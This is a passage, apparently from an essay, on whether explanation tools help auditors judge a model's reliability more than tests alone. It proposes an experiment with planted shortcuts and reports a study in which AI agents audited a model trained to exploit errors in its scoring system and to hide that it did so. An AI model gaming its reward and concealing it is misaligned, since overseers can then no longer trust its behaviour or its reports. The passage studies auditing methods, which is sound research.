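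To find out how much explanations add, researchers would have to compare people who have them with people who have only good tests. They could train many models, plant unfamiliar shortcuts in half, and randomly assign the models to teams of auditors. Every team would have the same time, data and access to medical experts, and could alter images or collect new ones. Half the teams would also get explanation tools. Each team would then predict how accurate its model would be at several new hospitals.

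The predictions matter more than whether a team can name the shortcut, because the dispute is about whether tests can reveal how reliable a model is. The sound models matter too, because a team that distrusted every model would flag all the faulty ones. The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 30% of teams without explanations and 50% of teams with explanations found the planted shortcut, the experiment would need about 90 teams of each kind, all with faulty models, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

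None of the studies described here made this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues included people who saw no explanations, but those people saw only the classifier's answers and could not run their own tests. Ribeiro's study had no separate group without explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer, using AI agents as auditors. The agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations were able to discover this root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. And when agents could search just the early training data, which contained documents about those errors,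 they did well and the descriptions did not help.

A pure reliabilist would hope for roughly this pattern, because the descriptions helped more to explain the model's behaviour than to discover it. But the evidence is limited, since it comes from one model with a planted fault. The researchers also counted an audit as successful only if it established that the model had knowledge of the errors it was exploiting, which favours a tool that reads internal activity. A fairer test for this question would score the auditors on how well they predicted the model's mistakes.
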